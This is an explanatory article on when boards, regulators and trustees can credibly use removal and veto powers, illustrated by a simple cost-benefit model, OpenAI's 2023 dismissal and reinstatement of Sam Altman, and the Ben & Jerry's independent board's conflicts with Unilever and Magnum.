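# Designing removal and veto powers that overseers of AI can actually use

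## What removal and veto powers are, and when a threat to use them is believed

A removal power is the right to dismiss someone from office. A veto is the right to stop or delay a particular action, such as the release of an AI model, without replacing anyone. Both are common powers of overseers, the people or bodies responsible for checking an organisation they do not run day to day. Company boards, regulators and trustees are all overseers.

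A removal or veto power is usable if its holder could exercise it and expect the decision to stand. A legal right alone does not guarantee this. Few people disputed the legal right of OpenAI's board to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back in the job within days.

### Where the power comes from

A board gets its power over executives from company law. In the United States, Delaware's law matters most because so many large companies incorporate there. Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, the board manages the business or directs the people who do, and the bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers such as the chief executive serve. In return, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*.

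The Michigan Legislature's *Business Corporation Act* (1972) is more explicit about dismissal. A board may remove, with or without cause, an officer it appointed, but the officer keeps any rights under contract, so a valid dismissal can still be expensive. The power to dismiss tends to belong to whoever made the appointment, and if the shareholders elected the officer, only they can remove him. The board can suspend that officer's authority, but only for cause.

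A regulator acts on a company from outside, using powers granted by statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for competition and consumer protection, administers about 80 statutes. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it makes rules with the force of law, investigates businesses, sues them and collects civil penalties in the billions of dollars. Such powers mostly affect what a company does, but some regulators, such as bank supervisors, can also remove the people who run it.

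Trustees usually get their power over a company through its shares. A Delaware company's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, may give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. If a trust holds that class, the trustees choose those directors. This power is real but indirect, because the trustees must rely on the directors to dismiss executives. If the trustees' choices are a minority of the board, the other directors can outvote them.

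Some of these people are mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees who can put a company's social purpose above its investors' wishes. Companies with mission guardians are often public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a stated public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific benefit named in its charter. In *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to soon, and lists AI among the industries where the form is now common.

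Directors of a PBC can lawfully act on reasons that would get other directors into trouble. When the board of an ordinary Delaware company sells control of it, the directors must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first ruling on the duties of PBC directors, issued on 29 July 2026. The judge held that PBC directors cannot aim at stockholder value alone, even in a sale of control. He also applied a safe harbour in the statute, which protects a director whose decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. The dispute was about a financing, so it is an inference, though a fairly natural one, that the same protection would cover directors who dismissed a chief executive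 for the sake of the mission.

The form does much less for anyone outside the company. The stated benefit does not create a duty from PBC directors to the public. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less). Stockholders also still elect and remove directors under the normal rules, so a director who puts the mission first and wins in court can still lose her seat at the next shareholder vote.

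### Removal runs in two directions

An overseer may be able to dismiss an executive, but somebody else may be able to dismiss the overseer. Both dismissals happened within eight months at Allegro, a Dallas software company, and the dispute led to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (2014).

Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro in 1984, ran it, and owned nearly all of it until 2007. In late 2007 and early 2008 the company sold preferred stock to outside investors for $40 million. Results then fell well short of projections. In the summer of 2012 one director told Klaassen bluntly that three votes on the five-person board could remove him, and the company's lawyer confirmed this when he asked. On 1 November the other four directors voted him out at a regular meeting, without warning him that the vote was coming, and made one of themselves, Raymond Hood,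 interim chief executive.

Klaassen still held most of the common stock. In June 2013 he used it to declare two of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him removed, Hood and George Simpkins, and he sued to get his job back. The courts held that he had validly removed Simpkins but not Hood. They upheld his own dismissal because Delaware law required no advance notice of the agenda at a regular board meeting. In any case, he had acquiesced by offering to help Hood after his removal, discussing a consulting role and taking seats on two board committees.

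How easily an overseer can be removed depends on the terms of the office. An overseer who serves at will can lose the job at any time, for any reason or none, while one removable only for cause can lose it only on grounds that a law or contract recognises. The FTC's statute listed those grounds as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Federal Reserve Act has only the words "for cause", which leaves judges to work out what counts. Company law has both kinds of tenure too. Delaware stockholders can normally remove a director with or without cause, but by default they need cause if the directors serve staggered terms.

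A long term of office alone gives an official little protection from removal. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which concerned an attempt to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, the U.S. Supreme Court majority pointed out that a fixed term without protection from removal limits how long someone can serve but doesn't guarantee them any minimum time in office.

For-cause protection often includes a right to notice and a hearing, so the person must hear the charges and have a chance to answer them before the decision takes effect. The hearing can be modest. Cook had a right to some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond and a deadline for responding, and the majority saw no reason why this couldn't be done in writing. A presidential social media post demanding her resignation did not meet these requirements. On 29 June 2026, the day of the Cook ruling, the court also held in the FTC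 case that the President may dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

The two directions affect each other. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would know it, and it would weigh on him "as he decided what to say and how to vote". An overseer who can lose her post for using a power may never use it, even if nobody explicitly threatens her.

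### Why a removal asks for more than a veto

Anyone who is removed has to be replaced by someone who will take the job, whom staff will follow, and whom customers and lenders will deal with. The handover also carries risk. Allegro's directors kept quiet before the vote because they worried about what Klaassen might do while he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees. They had a successor in the room and a resolution already drafted by a lawyer. Klaassen had made no such preparations earlier that year when he fired his head of sales, against the board's request and with no succession plan, four days before the end of the company's best sales quarter to date.

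A veto needs none of this, because the same people stay in their jobs and carry on with their work. The holder does need to hear about the action before it happens, and needs the stamina to say no again when the proposal comes back slightly altered. Overruling a veto is also less disruptive than reversing a dismissal, because the action simply goes ahead late, while a reinstated executive returns knowing who voted against him.

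A veto leaves the law unchanged, but circumstances may still change. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the charter of the Second Bank of the United States. The charter had an end date, so the veto ended the bank, and Congress did not set up another central bank for some 80 years. The veto worked without a successor institution, but the country could have used one, and the majority in Cook's case blames the financial panics that followed in no small part on Jackson's campaign against the bank. An overseer should check what happens by default before treating a veto as the mild option.

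### When a threat is believed

A small model helps to show why some threats work and others do not. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers come from no data. Let q be the chance that a decision stands, B the benefit if it does, C the cost of acting at all, and R the further loss if someone reverses it. The overseer gains by acting only if

qB − C − (1 − q)R > 0,

which rearranges to

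q > (C + R) / (B + R).

A dismissal would achieve more than a short delay, but it is harder to carry out and does far more harm if it is a mistake.

| | B | C | R | q must exceed | Net value at q = 0.4 | Net value at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 100 | 20 | 60 | 0.5 | −16 | 32 |
| Short delay | 30 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 7 | 17.5 |

Suppose that everyone puts q at 0.4, and the overseer tells the chief executive to change course or lose his job. He refuses. Doing nothing is now worth zero to her and dismissing him is worth minus 16, so she does nothing. An executive who can work this out in advance ignores the threat, however clear her legal right to dismiss him. If she threatens to delay his project instead, he should believe her, because at the same q she gains 7 by carrying out the threat. He may still decide that he can live with the delay.

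Most of the difficulty with the dismissal comes from R, the extra loss if it is reversed. If R were zero, the threshold would be C/B, or 0.2, the same as for the delay. This is one argument for graduated powers, which range from mild to severe and so give the overseer something she can credibly threaten when q is low.

The same calculation can include the overseer's own insecurity. If she is certain to lose her seat for ordering the delay, and she values that seat at 15, C rises from 2 to 17. The threshold for a short delay then rises from 0.2 to about 0.63, which is higher than the original threshold for a dismissal. An overseer who can be removed at will may therefore find a mild power no more usable than a drastic one.

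The model treats B as known, but overseers are often unsure of the facts. If there is only a 70% chance that the executive did what the overseer suspects, and dismissing an innocent one brings no benefit, then B falls to 70 and the threshold for dismissal rises to about 0.62. The model also leaves out reputation and repeated dealings. An overseer who backs down once will find it harder to make her next threat believed, so acting can be worthwhile even if it leaves her worse off today. She also depends on the executive for information month after month, and he can restrict it. The largest simplification is probably treating q as fixed, when both sides can influence it. An executive with loyal staff and friendly investors can lower it, and the overseer can raise it mainly by acting legitimately.

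### What makes a use of power legitimate

A use of power is legitimate here when its holder has legal authority, states her reasons, gives the person affected a chance to answer, and allows someone else to review the decision. These conditions are matters of fairness, but they also affect q, which depends on the people who could undo the decision: judges, shareholders, staff who might walk out, and investors who might withhold money.

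Authority comes first because a court can cancel an act that lacks it. Klaassen declared two directors removed on the same day, and the removal the court found legally invalid had no effect. Reasons let everyone else judge the decision. In Cook's case, the majority asked whether the stated cause truly implied unfitness for the office or was a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. Staff and investors will ask much the same about a dismissed chief executive, and will guess at the reasons if the overseer gives none.

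A chance to answer catches mistakes while they are still easy to correct, so it also reduces the doubt about facts that the model leaves out. Skipping it can invalidate the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court treated Cook's removal as void from the start because she had no hearing, without deciding whether the allegations of mortgage fraud were true. The President could try again with proper process, but ten months after his letter, Cook was still in office.

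Independent review lowers q for a badly founded decision, because the reviewer can reverse it. It can raise q for a well-founded one, because a decision that survives review is harder for everyone else to resist, and an overseer who expects review will prepare her case. This effect is most reliable where a court has the final say. Employees and investors do not have to respect a fair procedure, and they may fight a dismissal that no judge would overturn.

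Fair procedure also takes time. An executive who learns of the charges before the board votes can use that time to rally support, and one with enough shares can try to replace the board first. Klaassen argued that the directors had given him no warning for this reason, and they did not lose the case because of it. A board can avoid part of this problem by suspending the executive's authority first and hearing him afterwards. This protects the bank accounts and the evidence in the meantime, and the board does not need to find a permanent successor immediately.

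## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power this mission required, so in 2019 the nonprofit moved its business into a for-profit arm that could sell equity. OpenAI called the new arm a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn only up to a set limit, with any further returns going to the nonprofit.

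The nonprofit's directors kept full legal power over the for-profit arm (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). They chose their own successors and had no obligation to make money for investors. By 2023 Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit arm and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but had no vote on who sat on the board. Investors were also badly placed to sue, because usually only the directors and the state attorney general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*.

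Much of the detailed evidence about the dismissal comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's turn towards profit. The case went to trial in 2026.

### A majority of four

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, ran the company, and Brockman also chaired the board. Ilya Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent directors with no equity in OpenAI. If Altman and Brockman voted together, a majority against them required all four of the other members.

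Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that it hadn't been feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported that she described a pattern in Altman's behaviour involving honesty and candour, and couldn't point to a single decisive act. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little.

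When the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting material, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of persistently lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, with whom Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

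### From dismissal to reinstatement

At noon on Friday 17 November, the four directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They had voted 4–0 to remove him. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said it did so because Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors expected "a seamless transition".

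Brockman lost his board seat but was supposed to keep his job. He resigned within hours. The same day, SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports of three other senior departures, including the director of research. Microsoft had learned of the dismissal only moments before the public did. It declared its commitment to OpenAI and Murati that day but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors.

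The directors spent the weekend negotiating with Altman and the senior managers. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday they also discussed a merger in which the rival AI company Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were more receptive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The directors told staff in a memo that they stood by the dismissal as the only way to defend the mission. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team.

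On Monday 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of the board's four votes and could lawfully have refused.

The directors agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive on Tuesday 21 November, and the public announcement came the next day. He did not rejoin the board until the following March. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

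### Microsoft's offer and its computers

According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal his company had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could absorb Altman, Brockman and much of the staff. He did this because he feared a mass exit and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a competitor or joining Google or Musk's AI company, Courthouse News reported. Microsoft then assured every OpenAI employee of a job, so anyone who signed Monday's letter took very little personal risk.

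The offer also changed what the directors could achieve by refusing to reverse the dismissal. At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction could not be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it could be. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think these were extreme enough.

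Toner's answer makes sense in principle. The directors of a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe should be able to prefer no company to a dangerous one, and a board that really holds this view is hard to threaten. But Microsoft already had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and access to its know-how, according to Nadella's testimony in Piedmont Exedra. If it had also hired OpenAI's staff, it could have continued much of the work. Closing OpenAI would probably have moved the same researchers to Microsoft, which by Nadella's account was responsible to its shareholders.

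OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft had built supercomputers for it, and much of Microsoft's investment is believed to have come as cloud computing credits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Altman's earlier remark to an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Any new chief executive would have needed Microsoft's goodwill from the start, even if Microsoft never threatened to withdraw it.

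### Employees as "superstakeholders"

A sale of OpenAI employees' shares was pending when the board dismissed Altman. Outside investors began pulling out of the sale, and some considered marking the company's equity down to zero. The sale to Thrive Capital closed in February 2024, after Altman's return, and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Many of the people who signed the letter may have had a great deal of money at stake.

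*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds a general argument on this. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about "amoral drift", the tendency of listed companies to give up social commitments under pressure from the stock market. The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, which OpenAI did very thoroughly. But a young company can rarely afford to pay scarce researchers and suppliers entirely in cash, so it pays them partly in equity, which gives them a shareholder's interest in profit.

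Unlike ordinary shareholders, employees with equity can also cripple the company by leaving, and the note calls them "superstakeholders". Employees on a plain salary tend to prefer a stable employer to a risky and profitable one, because they bear the losses if it fails and get little of the gains. Equity gives them a share of the gains, and in a booming market for AI researchers, losing the job does them little harm. Investors had few ways to act against OpenAI's board, but the board had no protection against employees it could not replace.

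The note's account of the signatories' motives is openly speculative and hard to test, because loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision would have produced the same letter. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own equity, and that he voted to bring Altman back because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called it "a Hail Mary". He is one witness, his stake has since gained value, and most of the other signatories have not given evidence.

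Employees who left for Microsoft would have put their OpenAI equity at risk, so the threat to leave would normally have been expensive to carry out. Once investors were talking about that equity being worth nothing, staying under the board looked expensive too. This probably made the threat more believable, even if money was not every employee's motive.

Changing how the company pays employees might reduce the problem. One idea in the note is to grant them more shares if the company meets safety goals, but safety is difficult to measure, and a serious risk may only appear years after the shares have vested. Another is to pay staff in cash borrowed on terms that get worse for the company if it abandons its mission, but few investors want to lend on such terms. OpenAI needed so much money that neither idea looks adequate.

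### What the board prepared, and what it left out

After Altman's return, the new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, that the directors' public statement accurately gave their reasons, and that a loss of trust had caused the dismissal. They also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

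Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason to read the summary with some care. Its criticisms of the process nevertheless agree with Sutskever's testimony under oath that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a board that can dismiss at its discretion does not need grounds that compel it to act.

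The evidence was thin for such a large decision, and Sutskever had checked almost none of it. The memo named people the directors might want to talk to, but he knew of no discussion about contacting them, and it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people involved himself. According to one section, Altman had misled Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about putting a new model through the company's deployment safety board, but Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. He later admitted that he had only believed he knew the facts, and that secondhand knowledge calls for further investigation. Kwon was among the executives who confronted the board after the dismissal, and he accused the directors of breaching their duties.

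The brief public reason made things worse. A pattern of behaviour is hard to explain in a sentence, and the directors gave no examples. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them and called the episode "amateur city". Even Shear, their own choice as chief executive, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Staff had to guess why the board had acted, and many seem to have guessed that it had no good reason.

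Accounts differ on whether the board dismissed Altman over safety. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that the directors worried about the speed of commercialisation. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Both can be partly true, since Sutskever's memo described Altman's dishonesty as an obstacle to developing safe AGI. Toner explained the following month that the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, an explanation the board could have given staff on the Friday it dismissed him.

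The most damaging gap was probably the lack of a successor who would defend the decision. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, so the directors may well have assumed that she would. Toner testified that Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had weighed heavily in it. The Verge Today (2026) quotes Toner's remark that Murati was waiting to see how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". This is only Toner's side of the story, and she has an obvious interest in sharing the blame. But Murati did work for Altman's return while she held his job, and the board then replaced her. The signatories of Monday's letter listed her replacement among their complaints. Allegro's directors, by contrast,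 had installed one of the people who had voted with them.

By 2026 the case against Altman was more substantial than anything staff had heard in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati testified on video that he had undermined her and had not always told the truth. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer listed four former colleagues, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had said under oath that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings.

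On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors did not rule on the merits.

### Was the power ever usable?

One reading is that the dismissal would have failed whatever the board did. Microsoft's licence and computers and the employees' equity were in place long before 17 November, and better paperwork would not have removed them. Giving more warning might even have prevented the vote. Altman and Sutskever had discussed asking Toner to leave the board that autumn, after she published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever had at one point supported the idea. Two of the six directors were certain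 to oppose the dismissal, so losing one vote would have ended it. Toner and McCauley seem to have drawn a pessimistic lesson. Their May 2024 article in *The Economist*, which Fried and Reiter cite, was headlined "AI firms mustn't govern themselves".

The other reading is that the directors had a usable power and wasted it. They could have checked the memo, drafted a fuller explanation and secured a committed successor without telling Altman anything. Microsoft publicly backed Murati on the first day, so its public position was still open, although it was soon lobbying privately for Altman. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and a board that believes this has little reason to prepare an explanation for them.

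Poor preparation largely explains why the dismissal collapsed within five days, but it is much less certain that good preparation would have saved it. If the interim chief executive had confirmed the central complaints from her own experience on the Friday, the staff might have split, and Microsoft would have had less reason to prepare to hire them all. Some would still have left, and the share sale would still have been in trouble. The board would then have had to accept a smaller and poorer OpenAI for a while, which OpenAI's mission allowed but its dependence on Microsoft made hard.

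In the earlier model's terms, the directors acted as though q, the chance of their decision standing, were close to 1. The employees' equity and Microsoft's offer had made it far lower. R, the extra loss from a reversal, was large because three of the four directors lost their seats, and Sutskever and Murati both later left to start competing companies.

Suspending Altman during an inquiry might have reduced that loss, though staff could have revolted over a suspension too. Employee pressure could also return even though the 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit in control, because current and former employees are among those who together hold 47% of the for-profit company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

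## Ben and Jerry's independent board against Unilever

OpenAI's directors formally controlled their whole company. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had much narrower powers under a contract with the company's owner. They kept those powers for 25 years, until the owner changed the rules on who could be a director.

### What the owner promised in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to campaign politically as well as to sell ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual division of power, which Fried and Reiter describe in detail.

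Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, one with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own successors and the chair. Unilever promised not to remove any independent director unless a majority of them asked for it in writing. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said that permanence set this deal apart: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The directors quote this remark in a court brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

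The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and its brand's integrity, and it decided where the company's charitable money went. It could also veto the chief executive's product launches, changes to product standards, marketing and trademark licensing if a majority reasonably found them inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. Unilever kept finance, operations and everything else that the agreement did not give to the board. It also appointed the chief executive, to whom all staff ultimately reported, after consulting one or two directors in good faith.

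A decision about where to sell ice cream falls under both the board's authority and Unilever's. It involves a trademark licence, which the board could block, but it is also an operating decision with financial consequences, and Unilever controlled those decisions. When Unilever's shareholders later sued over a boycott of Israel, the judge held that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry it out, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*.

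The scope of the mission was also unclear. The mission could evolve if it stayed consistent with the company's "historical social mission", which the articles of incorporation describe as both progressive and nonpartisan. Fried and Reiter argue that the historical mission covered only matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to genetically modified ingredients, so a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside it. This reading is probably too narrow. The articles also mention eliminating injustice in international communities, and according to the directors' brief, the company campaigned on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it.

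### From private settlement to the Israeli licence

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and it says Unilever then dropped the plan. The board also resisted cheaper ingredients and released flavours in support of Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever, but never did. Most of these decisions cost Unilever fairly little, and probably less than a public fight would have.

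The dispute over the Israeli licence was much more expensive. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. In July 2020 the board resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories, and an amendment that October removed the territories from Zinger's licence. He kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers based on location. Fried and Reiter take this to mean that the board could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel altogether. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

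The directors did not fully control even this announcement. The chief executive added a promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had wanted a statement without that promise, and they told NBC that the published statement did not reflect their position.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone had $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger sued both companies, and the Israeli competition authority opened an investigation. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott.

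In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name but not the English trademark. The directors sued in July, saying that Unilever needed their consent. They had a plausible claim to a veto over this use of the brand, but the deal had already closed, so a veto could no longer stop it. A judge refused to issue an injunction, as the conservative blog Legal Insurrection reported in *Court Denies Ben & Jerry's Request to Stop Unilever's Already-Consummated Sale*.

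They settled that December. Unilever promised again to respect the board's authority. It also agreed to give $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent, and later to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever refused Mittal's first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024, less than two years after the settlement, the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked four statements on Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members personally. They later alleged that it had also suppressed criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring Ben and Jerry's.

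### Pressure on the chief executive, then on the directors

Unilever had promised not to dismiss the independent directors, but it could replace the chief executive, who had to carry out their decisions. Dave Stever, the chief executive, had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than 30 years. According to the directors' brief, Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice cream business, told him in February 2024, "You need to fix your board." Ter Kulve allegedly added that if the directors didn't change, he would get rid of them or fire Stever. Stever was also criticised in a performance review for giving in to the board's demands.

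In March 2025 Unilever told the directors that it would replace Stever within days. They say it gave this notice before anyone had appointed the advisory committee it had to consult, and allowed them four days to respond. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). If the directors' version is roughly right, any chief executive who cooperated with the board risked his job.

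Money was another source of pressure. Ben & Jerry's gave its charitable foundation about $5 million a year. Unilever demanded an audit, the first in 24 years, and cut off the funding in June 2025, saying the trustees had resisted basic oversight. The directors say the audit found no wrongdoing and that Unilever would not show them the report. A year later, the new owner still described itself as "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

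The new owner was The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever created by spinning off its ice cream brands in December 2025. Unilever kept 19.9% of it, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). The directors say Magnum had told investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change.

Within days Magnum amended the bylaws. A new nine-year term limit, which counted years already served, disqualified Mittal and two other directors. Magnum required the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned instead, leaving only the two company appointees. Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, the independent directors' nominee, although its chief executive had called his appointment "excellent news" a few days earlier.

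A retroactive term limit gave Magnum a way to replace the directors without formally dismissing anyone. The directors call this removal under another name. Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Whatever a court decides, the tactic is very close to stalling until the directors' terms expire.

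On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement's "plain meaning" did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own right over missed payments.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors, whose experience includes environmental justice, civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). The company also signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a company spokesperson said the appointments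 followed the merger agreement. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. In September Magnum accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*).

### Can guardians do too much?

People usually worry, as in the theory of amoral drift, that mission guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can measure profit and reward directors for it. It has no comparable measure of benefit to society, so it cannot give guardians an incentive to pursue the mission well. If the guardians also choose their own successors, they become what Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals", and nobody can replace them when they pursue the mission badly.

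They use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the danger that such guardians will harm investors and achieve the opposite of what the guardians wanted. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever suffered lawsuits, divestment and years of bad publicity, and the Israeli licensee, whose licence was about to expire, ended up with permanent rights. They read OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman the same way and favour letting a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians.

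Self-appointed trustees also control some large and successful companies. Fried and Reiter argue that this doesn't contradict the thesis, because these trustees want roughly what investors want. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate company, and uses its income from Hershey to support a school. Its trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware company, so its directors must put stockholders first.

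Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, is similar. The foundation that appoints most of its directors exists partly to give the company a stable base, which it does simply by keeping control. Its other purposes are medical research, diabetes hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian causes, all of which need steady cash from the company. Fried and Reiter set aside the engineering company Bosch and the clothing company Patagonia for a different reason. Neither has outside investors to harm.

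The distinction is sensible, because a trustee who needs dividends to run a school has little reason to start a boycott that endangers them. But it leaves only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fried and Reiter count only the first two as having guardians whom investors could not remove. They selected these companies because the mission could conflict sharply with profit, so it isn't surprising that conflict occurred. Two cases can show that guardians may do great damage, but they provide very little evidence of how often guardians will do so. As Fried and Reiter acknowledge, Ben & Jerry's had 21 years without an open breach before its four bad years.

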